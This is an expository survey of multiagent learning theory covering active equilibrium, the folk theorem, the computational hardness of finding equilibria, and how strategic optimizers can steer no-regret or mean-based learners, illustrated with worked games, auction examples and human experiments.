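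*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* conversely treats stationary Nash equilibrium as the special case of active equilibrium in which no agent updates its policy. Both descriptions are correct for repeated games, because active equilibrium generalises Nash equilibrium in stationary policies and is a special case of Nash equilibrium in history-dependent strategies.

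The paper also lists the cyclic equilibria of Zinkevich and colleagues as a special case, but these use discounted rewards, and an equilibrium under discounting can stop being one under the long-run average. In the stationary equilibrium of their two-state game, player 1 sends with probability 2/3, but always sending would raise player 1's long-run average reward from about 1.21 to about 1.24.

Whether tit-for-tat is a best response to itself also depends on the criterion. Garrido-Merchán analyses a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Against tit-for-tat with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 7.8, so tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself. With a discount factor of 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and alternating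 about 13.9, so tit-for-tat is a best response to itself.

### The folk theorem

Because active equilibria are Nash equilibria of the repeated game, the folk theorem applies to them. The theorem identifies the payoffs that a repeated game can support in equilibrium. It depends on the minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player $i$ when $i$ responds as well as possible:

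$$v_i=\min_{\pi_{-i}}\ \max_{a_i}\ u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minmax value is −2, because the opponent's most harmful action is to defect. In Bach or Stravinsky, it is 2/3. The column player can limit the row player to this value by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 2/3 from either concert.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, call a set of payoffs, one per player, enforceable if every player gets at least their minmax value. They call it feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the one-shot table, with rational weights. For long-run averages, the folk theorem has two parts:

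- In every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, the payoffs are enforceable.
- Every feasible and enforceable set of payoffs is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

The first part holds because a player can always best-respond to what the others are about to do, which earns at least the minmax value in every round. The proof of the second part constructs an equilibrium from a repeating schedule of joint actions. Because the weights are rational, such a schedule can produce the required average payoffs. Everyone follows the schedule, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever. The deviator may gain for one round, but this doesn't change the long-run average, and afterwards the deviator earns no more than under the schedule.

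Suppose that the players of the prisoner's dilemma repeat a three-round schedule in which both cooperate twice, and then the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player averages −2/3 and the column player −5/3. The column player would earn more from constant mutual cooperation, but any departure from the schedule leads to permanent defection and an average of −2. Each player's strategy needs only four memory states, one for each round of the schedule and one for punishment. The pair of strategies is therefore an active equilibrium if the agents may use such rules.

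Some active equilibria are bad for both players. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players could repeat a four-round cycle in which they meet at Bach, meet at Stravinsky, and then miss each other twice. Each averages 0.75, half of what they would get by alternating between Bach and Stravinsky. The threat of punishment can keep both players to this cycle because 0.75 is above 2/3, the lowest average payoff to which a player can be held.

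The threat might not be believable, because if the row player deviates and then always chooses Bach, the column player earns 1/3 per round by carrying out the punishment but could earn 1 by choosing Bach too. Active equilibrium does not rule out such threats, because it compares only complete plans from the start of play. The stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium requires that no player gain by deviating after any history, but this removes few payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved that sufficiently patient players can reach any payoffs strictly above their minmax values in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With more than two players, the result also needs a condition on how much their payoffs can vary independently.

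### What inclusion implies about performance

Kim and colleagues conclude from the generality of active equilibrium that its worst performance is at least as good as the best performance of other concepts. This does not follow. In a repeated game, every stationary Nash equilibrium is also an active equilibrium, since nobody can profit from influencing opponents who never update. If $N$ is the set of stationary Nash equilibria, $A$ is the set of active equilibria and $W$ is any measure of how good an outcome is, then

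$$\max_{e\in A}W(e)\ \ge\ \max_{e\in N}W(e),\qquad \min_{e\in A}W(e)\ \le\ \min_{e\in N}W(e).$$

The best active equilibrium is at least as good as the best stationary Nash equilibrium, and the worst active equilibrium is at least as bad as the worst stationary Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, permanent mutual defection is an active equilibrium.

Equilibrium selection is therefore still a problem. Garrido-Merchán notes that saying two agents reached an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing, because nearly every payoff above the minmax values is an equilibrium payoff. Whether the agents cooperate depends on their learning rule, how much they can remember, how heavily they discount, and whether they share a source of randomness. Two experiments with the same learning algorithm could therefore get opposite results if the other settings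 differ.

Vanishing noise does not solve the problem either, because it selects a long-run distribution only once the update rules are given.

Another way to choose among equilibria is to add a standard of fairness. The egalitarian criterion maximizes the smallest gain any player makes over their minmax value. In Bach or Stravinsky, it selects a payoff of 1.5 for each player, 5/6 above their minmax value. But this standard is not part of the definition of equilibrium, and self-interested agents have no reason to adopt it unless their design or history leads them to.

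### Does restricting the update rules help?

Defenders of active equilibrium can reply that it is meant to avoid considering every possible strategy. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with non-stationary Nash equilibrium, which allows any infinite sequence of policies. In an active equilibrium, an update rule constrains how each policy follows from the last, and the paper calls this concept more refined and practical.

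The restriction can also make the concept more realistic. A pricing program that runs Q-learning will not switch to an elaborate schedule of punishments. If its owner chooses among several learning algorithms, an equilibrium among those algorithms is more relevant than one among all possible strategies. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, had already required the learning algorithms to be in equilibrium.

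However, the definition doesn't specify which rules are available, and the number of equilibria depends on them. With the three rules in the table above, the prisoner's dilemma has two equilibria. Without tit-for-tat, only mutual defection remains. If players can choose any finite automaton, the folk theorem applies and there are infinitely many.

Restricting the rules available to players can create equilibria, because it also removes deviations. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium only when the players cannot count the rounds up to ten. Mor and colleagues report that limiting even one player's memory can make it possible to achieve in equilibrium every payoff pair in the individually rational region, where both players get at least their minmax values. Anyone claiming that an outcome is an active equilibrium therefore needs to specify which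 update rules the agents could have used instead.

### Finding an equilibrium for two players

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of any two-player repeated game with long-run average payoffs, whereas finding one in a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-hard. The repeated problem is easier because strategies can depend on history, so players can use threats instead of having to make each other indifferent in every round.

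The folk theorem suggests how to do this with linear programming. With two players, each minmax value is the value of a zero-sum game, which a linear program can compute along with the punishment. Another linear program can then find weights $\alpha_a$ on the joint actions that maximise the smallest gain $z$ over the minmax values:

$$\max_{\alpha,\,z}\ z\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_a\alpha_a u_i(a)-v_i\ge z\ \text{ for both players},\qquad \sum_a\alpha_a=1,\qquad \alpha_a\ge0.$$

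The optimal $z$ is never negative, because every one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium and its payoffs are enforceable. In Bach or Stravinsky, the solution puts weight 1/2 on each concert. The weights determine a schedule, which may be very long if their denominators are large. Counters keep its description short, because a rule that plays one joint action a million times needs to store only the current count.

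de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to two players who repeatedly play a game with several states. Their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, and part of it searches for an approximation of the egalitarian outcome. In a set of grid games, its solutions produced higher social welfare than those of competing algorithms.

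These results also hold for active equilibrium if the available update rules include the schedules and punishments that the algorithms produce. Other rules can be left out, because a strategy that withstands every deviation also withstands a smaller set of them. But if the agents can choose only between different settings of Q-learning, the algorithms may return strategies that no agent can use. When each of two players has a short list of $m$ rules with small memories, one can compute the long-run average payoffs for all $m^2$ pairs and check whether any pair is an equilibrium, though there may be none.

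Computing an equilibrium for both players is also easier than discovering one through play. Mor and colleagues describe automata for the prisoner's dilemma that follow a schedule and punish any departure from it. An opponent who does not know a 20-round schedule has about a one in a million chance of guessing every move correctly. If the opponent can end the punishment only by playing a secret sequence of moves, learning the automaton can take exponentially long.

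### Three or more players

In a three-player game, two players may need to punish the third, and the best way to do so is hard to compute. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that even approximating a player's minmax value in such games is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph's nodes with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour.

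In the constructed game, each punisher names a node and a colour. The third player picks one of the punishers and guesses their node, and wins 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers' colours reveal an invalid colouring. If the graph has $n$ nodes and a valid colouring exists, the punishers can hold the third player to an expected payoff of $1/n$ by choosing nodes at random and colouring them consistently. If no valid colouring exists, the third player can get at least $1/n+1/(3n^2)$. For ten nodes, the payoffs are 0.1 and at least about 0.103, and telling these cases apart would reveal whether the graph can be coloured.

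Borgs and colleagues used a second construction to rule out an algorithm that finds an equilibrium without computing any minmax values. They start with a two-player one-shot game and add a "kibitzer", who picks one of the players and suggests a different action. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever the suggested action would have gained. If the suggested action would have lowered the player's payoff, the kibitzer pays the player instead. For example, if both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and the kibitzer tells the row player to defect, the row player pays 1, because defecting would have raised their payoff from −1 to 0.

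Every participant can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 0. A player can best-respond to the other player, and the kibitzer can pick the row player and draw a suggestion from that player's own mixed strategy. Payments always sum to zero, so everyone must get exactly 0 in equilibrium. The players must therefore use a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round. Otherwise, the kibitzer could profit in one round and then return to its safe strategy, which guarantees at least 0 despite any punishment.

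An efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in three-player repeated games could also be used to find them efficiently in two-player one-shot games. Borgs and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the repeated games unless every PPAD problem has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem covers approximate equilibria and discounted payoffs. It also implies that no efficient learning rule, including the no-regret rules, is always a best response when all the other players use it.

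### When deviators have limited computing power

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its assumptions. Borgs and colleagues limit the computing power of the equilibrium strategies but not of the deviations. Halpern and colleagues limit both and let players keep private memories. They can then find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, assuming secure public-key encryption exists. Such encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

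Their strategy works as follows:

1. The players follow a fixed schedule of joint actions.
2. If someone deviates, the others publish encryption keys, using their moves in the game to spell them out. One of them chooses a random seed and sends it to the other punishers in encrypted form.
3. The punishers use the seed to generate the same stream of apparently random numbers. They use it to coordinate their punishment for the rest of the game.

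A shared secret makes punishment easier to compute because the punishers no longer have to randomise independently. In the kibitzer game, they only need a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game, which linear programming can find. A kibitzer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the encrypted messages and predict the players' moves. Only a Nash equilibrium would then keep its profit at 0.

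Halpern and colleagues also constructed a version in which the threats are credible. Punishment lasts for a limited time, so carrying it out remains worthwhile, and the players replace their keys regularly so that nobody gains much from guessing one.

Both sides of this dispute use discounted payoffs, so their results do not transfer directly to active equilibrium. The kibitzer argument still works for long-run averages if three conditions hold: the update rules are deterministic, the algorithm lists all their memory states in a table, and every agent may switch to a rule that tracks the others' memory. The kibitzer can then make its most profitable suggestion in every round. Since these profits are never negative and must average 0 in equilibrium, they must be 0 in every recurring memory state. Any of those states gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which an algorithm can read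 from the table. Finding an active equilibrium for three or more players is therefore PPAD-hard under these conditions.

The requirement that the algorithm return a table is essential. If it may return short programs instead, it can give every agent the same brute-force search for an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The agents run a few steps of the search per round and play the equilibrium forever once they find it. The search could take exponentially many rounds, but a finite delay does not change the long-run average payoff, and no agent can gain more than the approximation error by deviating. This active equilibrium is easy to write down, but the agents may not start playing the Nash equilibrium within any useful time.

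The long-run average also weakens the encrypted punishment. In Halpern and colleagues' construction, the punishers need to keep the seed secret only until discounting makes the remaining payoffs too small to matter. Under a long-run average, a deviator has unlimited time and could try every possible seed, find the right one and predict the punishers' moves from then on.

The two papers that introduced and defended active equilibrium prove no theorem about the complexity of finding one. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* has three propositions, which concern the uniqueness of the long-run distribution, an equation for a policy's value, and the gradient used to improve the policy. It also says that non-stationary equilibria are generally intractable because the sequence of policies is unconstrained, but Littman and Stone's algorithm handles unconstrained strategies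 for two players, and the backward induction described earlier finds non-stationary coarse correlated equilibria efficiently. Kim and colleagues leave systematic algorithms for finding active equilibria, such as a form of value iteration, to future work.

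## What an agent can gain by steering a learner

In an active equilibrium, every agent's way of learning must be a best response to the others'. The value of influence is easier to measure when only one side is strategic. Suppose an optimizer knows a learner's update rule, and the learner keeps following that rule whatever the optimizer does. The optimizer's natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, because playing the same strategy for long enough may work as well as committing to it publicly. In the Stackelberg game with actions Up and Down, $V$ is 3⅔ per round, or 3 if the row player must commit to a single action.

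### Reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always chooses the action that would be best to commit to. In any Nash equilibrium, the long-lived player's payoff then has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg value for single actions as the discount factor approaches 1.

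The proof, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, presents it, counts how often the opponents can be surprised. In the Stackelberg game, let $\mu_t$ be the probability they assign in round $t$ to the row player being committed to Up, and let $p_t$ be the total probability they assign to seeing Up in that round. If the row player chooses Up, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{t+1}=\frac{\mu_t}{p_t}.$$

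An opponent chooses Left only if $p_t$ is at most 1/3. Each time an opponent chooses Left and the row player chooses Up, $\mu_t$ at least triples. Since $\mu_t$ cannot exceed 1, if it starts at 1% and the row player always chooses Up, at most four opponents ever choose Left. The row player then earns 1 in at most four rounds and 3 in all the others. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted average payoff is at least 2.92 per round. Every equilibrium must give the row player at least this much, because always choosing Up is an available strategy. If $\mu_t$ started at one in a million, the limit would rise only from four opponents to twelve.

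This argument requires opponents who care only about the current round. A long-lived opponent might see Up in every round and still choose Left, for fear that the row player will start punishing them once they choose Right. Wolitzky describes a game in which two equally patient players each receive 1 if both choose one particular action and nothing otherwise. Even when each player has a small chance of being committed to that action, some equilibria give both almost nothing. In Bach or Stravinsky, two long-lived players would want conflicting reputations, and they cannot both earn 2.

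Reputations can also fade. When opponents observe actions imperfectly, a long-lived player does best by occasionally exploiting a good reputation, and under fairly general conditions these lapses eventually destroy it. The theorem still holds because a player who discounts future payoffs gets most of the value from early rounds, but it does not guarantee high payoffs in the distant future.

### What a no-regret learner concedes

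Like the short-lived opponents, most learning algorithms react to past play without planning ahead. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) works out how much an optimizer can earn against several kinds of learner in a two-player game.

| Learner | Optimizer's average payoff over many rounds |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Can get at least about $V$ |
| No-regret learner with only two actions, or in a zero-sum game | Can get about $V$ and no more |
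| No-swap-regret learner | Can get about $V$ and no more |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | Can get more than $V$ in some games |

The optimizer secures $V$ by playing the Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best for the learner. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose other responses in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of the other actions always matches or beats.

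In the Stackelberg game, suppose the row player uses Down with probability 0.6 instead of the ideal 2/3. The learner then earns 0.8 per round from Right and 0.6 from Left. When payoffs range from 0 to 2, the bound for multiplicative weights allows a regret of about 118 over 10,000 rounds, so the learner can choose Left in at most about 590 rounds on average. The row player earns 3.6 when the learner chooses Right and 1.6 when it chooses Left, so the row player averages at least 3.48 per round.

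The guarantee weakens with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer earns less than the Stackelberg value, which is defined by assuming that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. The optimizer can still secure the value it would get if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium.

The upper limits in the table can rule out cooperation as well as exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gets exactly 1 less by cooperating than by defecting in the same round. A no-regret learner therefore cooperates in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, and no optimizer can average more than −2. An optimizer could get the Q-learner described earlier to cooperate by defecting for a while, after which both players earned −1 per round. That learner had a regret of 1 per round, but it was better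 off than a no-regret learner would have been.

### Swap regret

Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret allows a separate replacement for each of the learner's actions:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(\phi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\right],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action. For example, $\phi$ might replace rock by paper and leave scissors alone. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret falls to zero as $T$ grows. If all players learn this way, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, not just the coarse ones.

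Grouping the rounds by the learner's action shows why the optimizer cannot beat $V$ against such a learner. Within the group for an action $b$, the frequencies of the optimizer's actions form a mixed strategy. If $b$ were clearly not a best response to that strategy, the learner could gain by replacing $b$ throughout the group, so its swap regret would be high. In nearly all rounds, then, the learner's action is a best response to the optimizer's average play in that round's group. By the definition of the Stackelberg value, the optimizer averages at most $V$ in each such group.

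With only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough for this. The only new replacement swaps the two actions everywhere, and its gain equals the gain from always playing one action plus the gain from always playing the other, neither of which can grow in proportion to $T$. The row player in the Stackelberg game therefore cannot earn more than 3⅔ per round in the long run against a no-regret learner, however it times its actions.

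*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that, conversely, for any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient to prevent such gains in games where both players know all the payoffs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the optimizer's average payoff may fall to $V$ very slowly, and that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves in sequence.

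An optimizer who does not know the learner's payoffs has to discover its Stackelberg strategy through play, and how long this takes can depend on the learner's algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs a game with $M$ actions in which the optimizer needs polynomially many rounds in $M$ against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially many against mean-based learners. Not knowing the payoffs can therefore make it hard to exploit a learner that would otherwise be easy to exploit.

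### Building up a score and using the lag

Mean-based learners, such as those using multiplicative weights, rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's, so they react slowly when an opponent changes its play after a long consistent period. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit this delay in the following game, where the optimizer chooses the row. The learner's payoff for (Top, Left) is 0.1 here, but in their version it is a small number that depends on the learning algorithm.

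| Lag game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like (Bottom, Right), where its payoff is 2. But if it commits to Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner prefers Middle. If the probability is 1/2 or less, the optimizer's expected payoff from Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

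Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table lists the total each of the learner's actions would have earned.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
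| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game is over | 900 |

During the first half, Top gives Left a small lead and pushes Middle far behind. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Middle becomes the learner's best action, but its total payoff is still −500. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and Right then leads for the remaining 450, until Middle catches up at the end. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, averaging 0.9 over the whole game.

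The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by choosing Middle whenever it chose Right. The same strategy works against any mean-based learner, apart from losses that become negligible relative to the length of the game.

The gain depends on stopping at the right time. If the optimizer continued with Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Middle. Rebuilding Left's lead would take more than 4,500 rounds of Top, and the optimizer would lose 2 in almost every round. The optimizer could instead keep the learner at Right by playing Top as often as Bottom, but it would average 0 from then on. Under the long-run average reward used in active equilibrium, this plan earns nothing extra, however much it gains over a known number of rounds. A lasting gain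 requires a sequence of actions the optimizer can repeat. Deng and colleagues point out that such a sequence exists if the optimizer can earn more than $V$ while returning the learner's totals to their starting values, or to a scaled-up version of them.

They describe the general task as a control problem whose state is the learner's total for each action. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that finding a near-optimal sequence is NP-hard in general, but in some markets the structure of the game makes a good strategy easy to find.

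### Selling to a learning buyer

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) had already found large gains from steering in auctions. In its model, one seller offers an item to one buyer in every round. The buyer's value for the item varies randomly between rounds, and the buyer learns the best bid for each value separately.

In their example, the value is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The average value is 1/2. A seller who charges the same price in every round can earn at most 1/4 per round. But suppose the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1 during the first half of the game and charges such bidders a price of 1 during the second half. A mean-based buyer behaves as follows over 1,200 rounds:

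- With a value of 1, the buyer always bids 1, because the price never exceeds the value.
- With a value of 1/2, bidding 1 builds up a surplus in the first half that lasts until the end of the second. The buyer keeps buying at twice the item's value.
- With a value of 1/4, the surplus grows by 1/4 per round and then shrinks by 3/4 per round, so the buyer stops after round 800.

Each of these surpluses is the total that bidding 1 would have earned if the buyer had held that value in every round. The seller collects 1 in each of rounds 601 to 800, and after that only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time. Expected revenue is 200 + 200 = 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. With more bidding options, the seller can bring revenue arbitrarily close to 600, the items' full value to the buyer. The same auction achieves this for every distribution of values, so the seller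 does not need to know which one applies. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends nearly full extraction to several mean-based buyers.

Braverman and colleagues also found a learning rule that prevents this. The buyer compares fixed bids and also checks whether they would have done better by bidding as they did when the value was lower. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would notice that stopping after round 800 was better. Against such a buyer, the seller can earn no more than with the best fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds. Whether a player would adopt a rule that resists steering depends on what the other side would do in response.

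The nearly complete extraction depends on an unusual auction that tempts buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. If mean-based buyers never overbid, the seller can still gain by lowering the minimum price over time, which raises revenue from 300 to 350 in the example. The evidence that real bidders are this vulnerable is indirect. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's advertising auctions in which most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning, but no-regret learners are not necessarily mean-based.

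### What remains in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the optimizer can earn more than the game's value only if the learner earns less than it could have. Let $v$ be the value to the optimizer, the average it can guarantee against any opponent. Whatever mixture of actions the optimizer uses over $T$ rounds, some fixed action of the learner would have held it to at most $vT$. The learner does at most its regret worse than that action, so an optimizer that plays well enough to secure the value gets

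$$vT\ \le\ \text{optimizer's total}\ \le\ vT+\mathrm{Reg}(T).$$

An optimizer therefore cannot make gains proportional to $T$ against a no-regret learner. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied how much an optimizer can still gain against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. They identified two sources of surplus.

Passive surplus comes from the time the learner takes to abandon bad actions. Suppose the optimizer keeps playing a strategy that guarantees $v$, and one of the learner's two actions gives the learner a payoff 1 lower per round than the other. Under multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$, the learner still plays the bad action with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta t})$ after $t$ rounds. Summed over all rounds, the optimizer's surplus is about $\ln 2/\eta$. In general, passive surplus is proportional to the number of bad actions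 divided by $\eta$.

In matching pennies, there is no passive surplus, because both of the learner's actions are equally good against a fair coin. Active surplus comes from making the learner chase a moving target. Let the optimizer be the row player, who wants the coins to match, and let it alternate between heads and tails. In the first round, the learner is equally likely to show either side, so the optimizer averages 0. Having seen heads, the learner shifts slightly towards tails, just as the optimizer switches to tails. The optimizer's expected payoff in that round is

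$$\frac{e^{\eta}-e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}}\approx\eta.$$

The learner's totals are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. Over $T$ rounds, the optimizer gains about $\eta T/2$. The table compares the two examples for 10,000 rounds.

| Step size | Passive surplus | Active surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 498 |

A learner that adapts slowly loses more while abandoning bad actions, and one that adapts quickly is easier to lead back and forth. These two losses are equal, at about 59 each, when the step size is about 0.012. A learner minimises the combined surplus with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, and the surplus then grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, which is too slow to affect the long-run average reward. But a learner that never changes its step size keeps losing at a steady rate, which is about 0.05 per round in matching pennies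 with a step size of 0.1.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that active surplus is available with high probability in large games with random payoffs. The surplus they guarantee is tiny because the constant multiplying $\eta T$ shrinks with the sixth power of the number of cells in the payoff table. With three actions per player and a learner that uses multiplicative weights, the constant is below one in a million. The alternating strategy in matching pennies earns far more than this general bound.

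These strategies assume that the optimizer knows the learner's rule and that the learner observes payoffs exactly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines whether noisy payoffs and shrinking step sizes protect the learner. Under certain conditions, noise and shrinking steps limit the optimizer to a constant surplus if it uses a fixed strategy chosen without regard to the length of the game. An optimizer that accounts for how noise changes the learner's responses can still gain in proportion to $1/\eta_T$ in some games, where $\eta_T$ is the final step size. In others, alternation earns an amount proportional to the sum of the step sizes. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$, both amounts grow like $\sqrt T$. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, without noise, the optimizer can achieve the same growth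 rates for passive and active surplus by playing sequences of single actions instead of randomising.

### People against learning algorithms

People often try to steer learning algorithms without being told how they work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people played 40 rounds of a market game against a computer. Each side chose a quantity to produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price was 109 minus the total quantity, with a minimum of 0. In the Nash equilibrium, each side produces 36 and earns 1,296 per round. A player who could commit to producing 54 would earn 1,458, because the other side's best response is to produce 27.

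The computer used one of five learning rules, most with some added randomness. The participants knew they were playing a computer but not which rule it followed. Most played over the internet for a place on a public high-score list, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. On average, people produced about 48 and the computers about 34. Against a computer that best-responded to the previous round, 19% of first-time players produced at least 50 in nearly every round, as did 32% of repeat players.

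One participant found a better strategy than constant high production, which was to repeat a cycle of four quantities with slight variations. Without the computer's random variation, the cycle works as follows.

| Round of the cycle | Person produces | Computer produces | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 4 | 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

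Flooding the market costs 108 in the first round but drives the computer out of the market in the second. The average profit is 1,520, which is above the Stackelberg value and only 2 below that of the best possible cycle. This does not contradict the limits for no-regret learners, because a computer that responds only to the previous round can have high regret.

People who earned high profits may have predicted the computer well without steering it. Dürsch and colleagues therefore simulated a player who knew the computer's next move exactly, including its random variation, and best-responded without considering later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against three of the five rules: best response, reinforcement learning, and trial and error. They could do so only by influencing the computer's later moves, although luck also mattered against reinforcement learning.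 The most successful participant averaged 2,117 per round because that algorithm happened to settle on producing about 10.

Steering was slower against fictitious play, which responds to the whole history. It failed against a computer that copied whichever side had earned more in the previous round. That computer matched high quantities rather than reducing its own, so prices collapsed, and people earned less than half as much as they did against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. The computer still earned more than its human opponents.

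Even against best response, fictitious play and trial and error, first-time players averaged slightly less than the Nash profit, although they earned more than the computers. Repeat players did better, but those on the internet had chosen to come back, so the improvement may partly reflect who returned. Incentives also mattered, as people playing against trial and error produced about 49 on average on the internet but only 38 in the laboratory, where they played for money. In a similar experiment in which people played each other, they were also much less aggressive than against the computers.

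## How hard it is to compute a steering strategy

An optimizer that knows a learner's update rule still has to find a good sequence of actions. The difficulty depends mainly on how many internal states the learner can have. If a computer can list them all, steering is an ordinary planning problem. Multiplicative weights and similar rules have far too many states to list, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the steering problem in general games unless P = NP.

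### When the learner's states fit in a list

Let $z=(s,\theta)$ combine the state of the game with the internal state of the learner. The optimizer's action $a$ and the learner's known rule determine the expected reward $r(z,a)$ and the probability $P(z'\mid z,a)$ of each next combination. The optimizer therefore faces a Markov decision process, and linear programming can solve it. For the long-run average reward, let $x(z,a)$ be the share of steps in which the combination is $z$ and the optimizer takes action $a$. The program is

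$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{z,a}x(z,a)\,r(z,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(z',a)=\sum_{z,a}x(z,a)\,P(z'\mid z,a)\ \text{for every } z',\qquad \sum_{z,a}x(z,a)=1.$$

The first constraint requires play to enter and leave each combination equally often. If play can get stuck in one part of the state space, the program also needs constraints that describe the starting point.

In the Bach or Stravinsky example, the column player switches to Bach after the row player has chosen it three times in a row. The counter has four values and the row player has two actions, so the program has eight variables. Its solution puts all the weight on choosing Bach when the counter is full, which earns the row player 2 per round.

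If nothing is random, computing a steering strategy means finding the cycle with the highest average reward in a graph of states. In the market experiment by Dürsch and colleagues, one computer opponent played a best response to the previous round, and that response was never more than 54 units. With whole-number quantities, it had only 55 possible next moves, so a short calculation finds the best cycle against it.

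### Automata and programs as opponents

Economists studied this problem for finite automata long before the work on no-regret learners. Gilboa (1988) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is difficult otherwise. The number of players matters because the combinations of their memory states multiply, so ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect, because a player who knows only that the opponent is one of ten automata may have to track what state each of them would be in.

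A best response to one automaton needs no more memory states than the automaton itself. Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, showed that finding a best response becomes NP-hard if the responding player must use an automaton below a given size, even though a smaller automaton is simpler to run.

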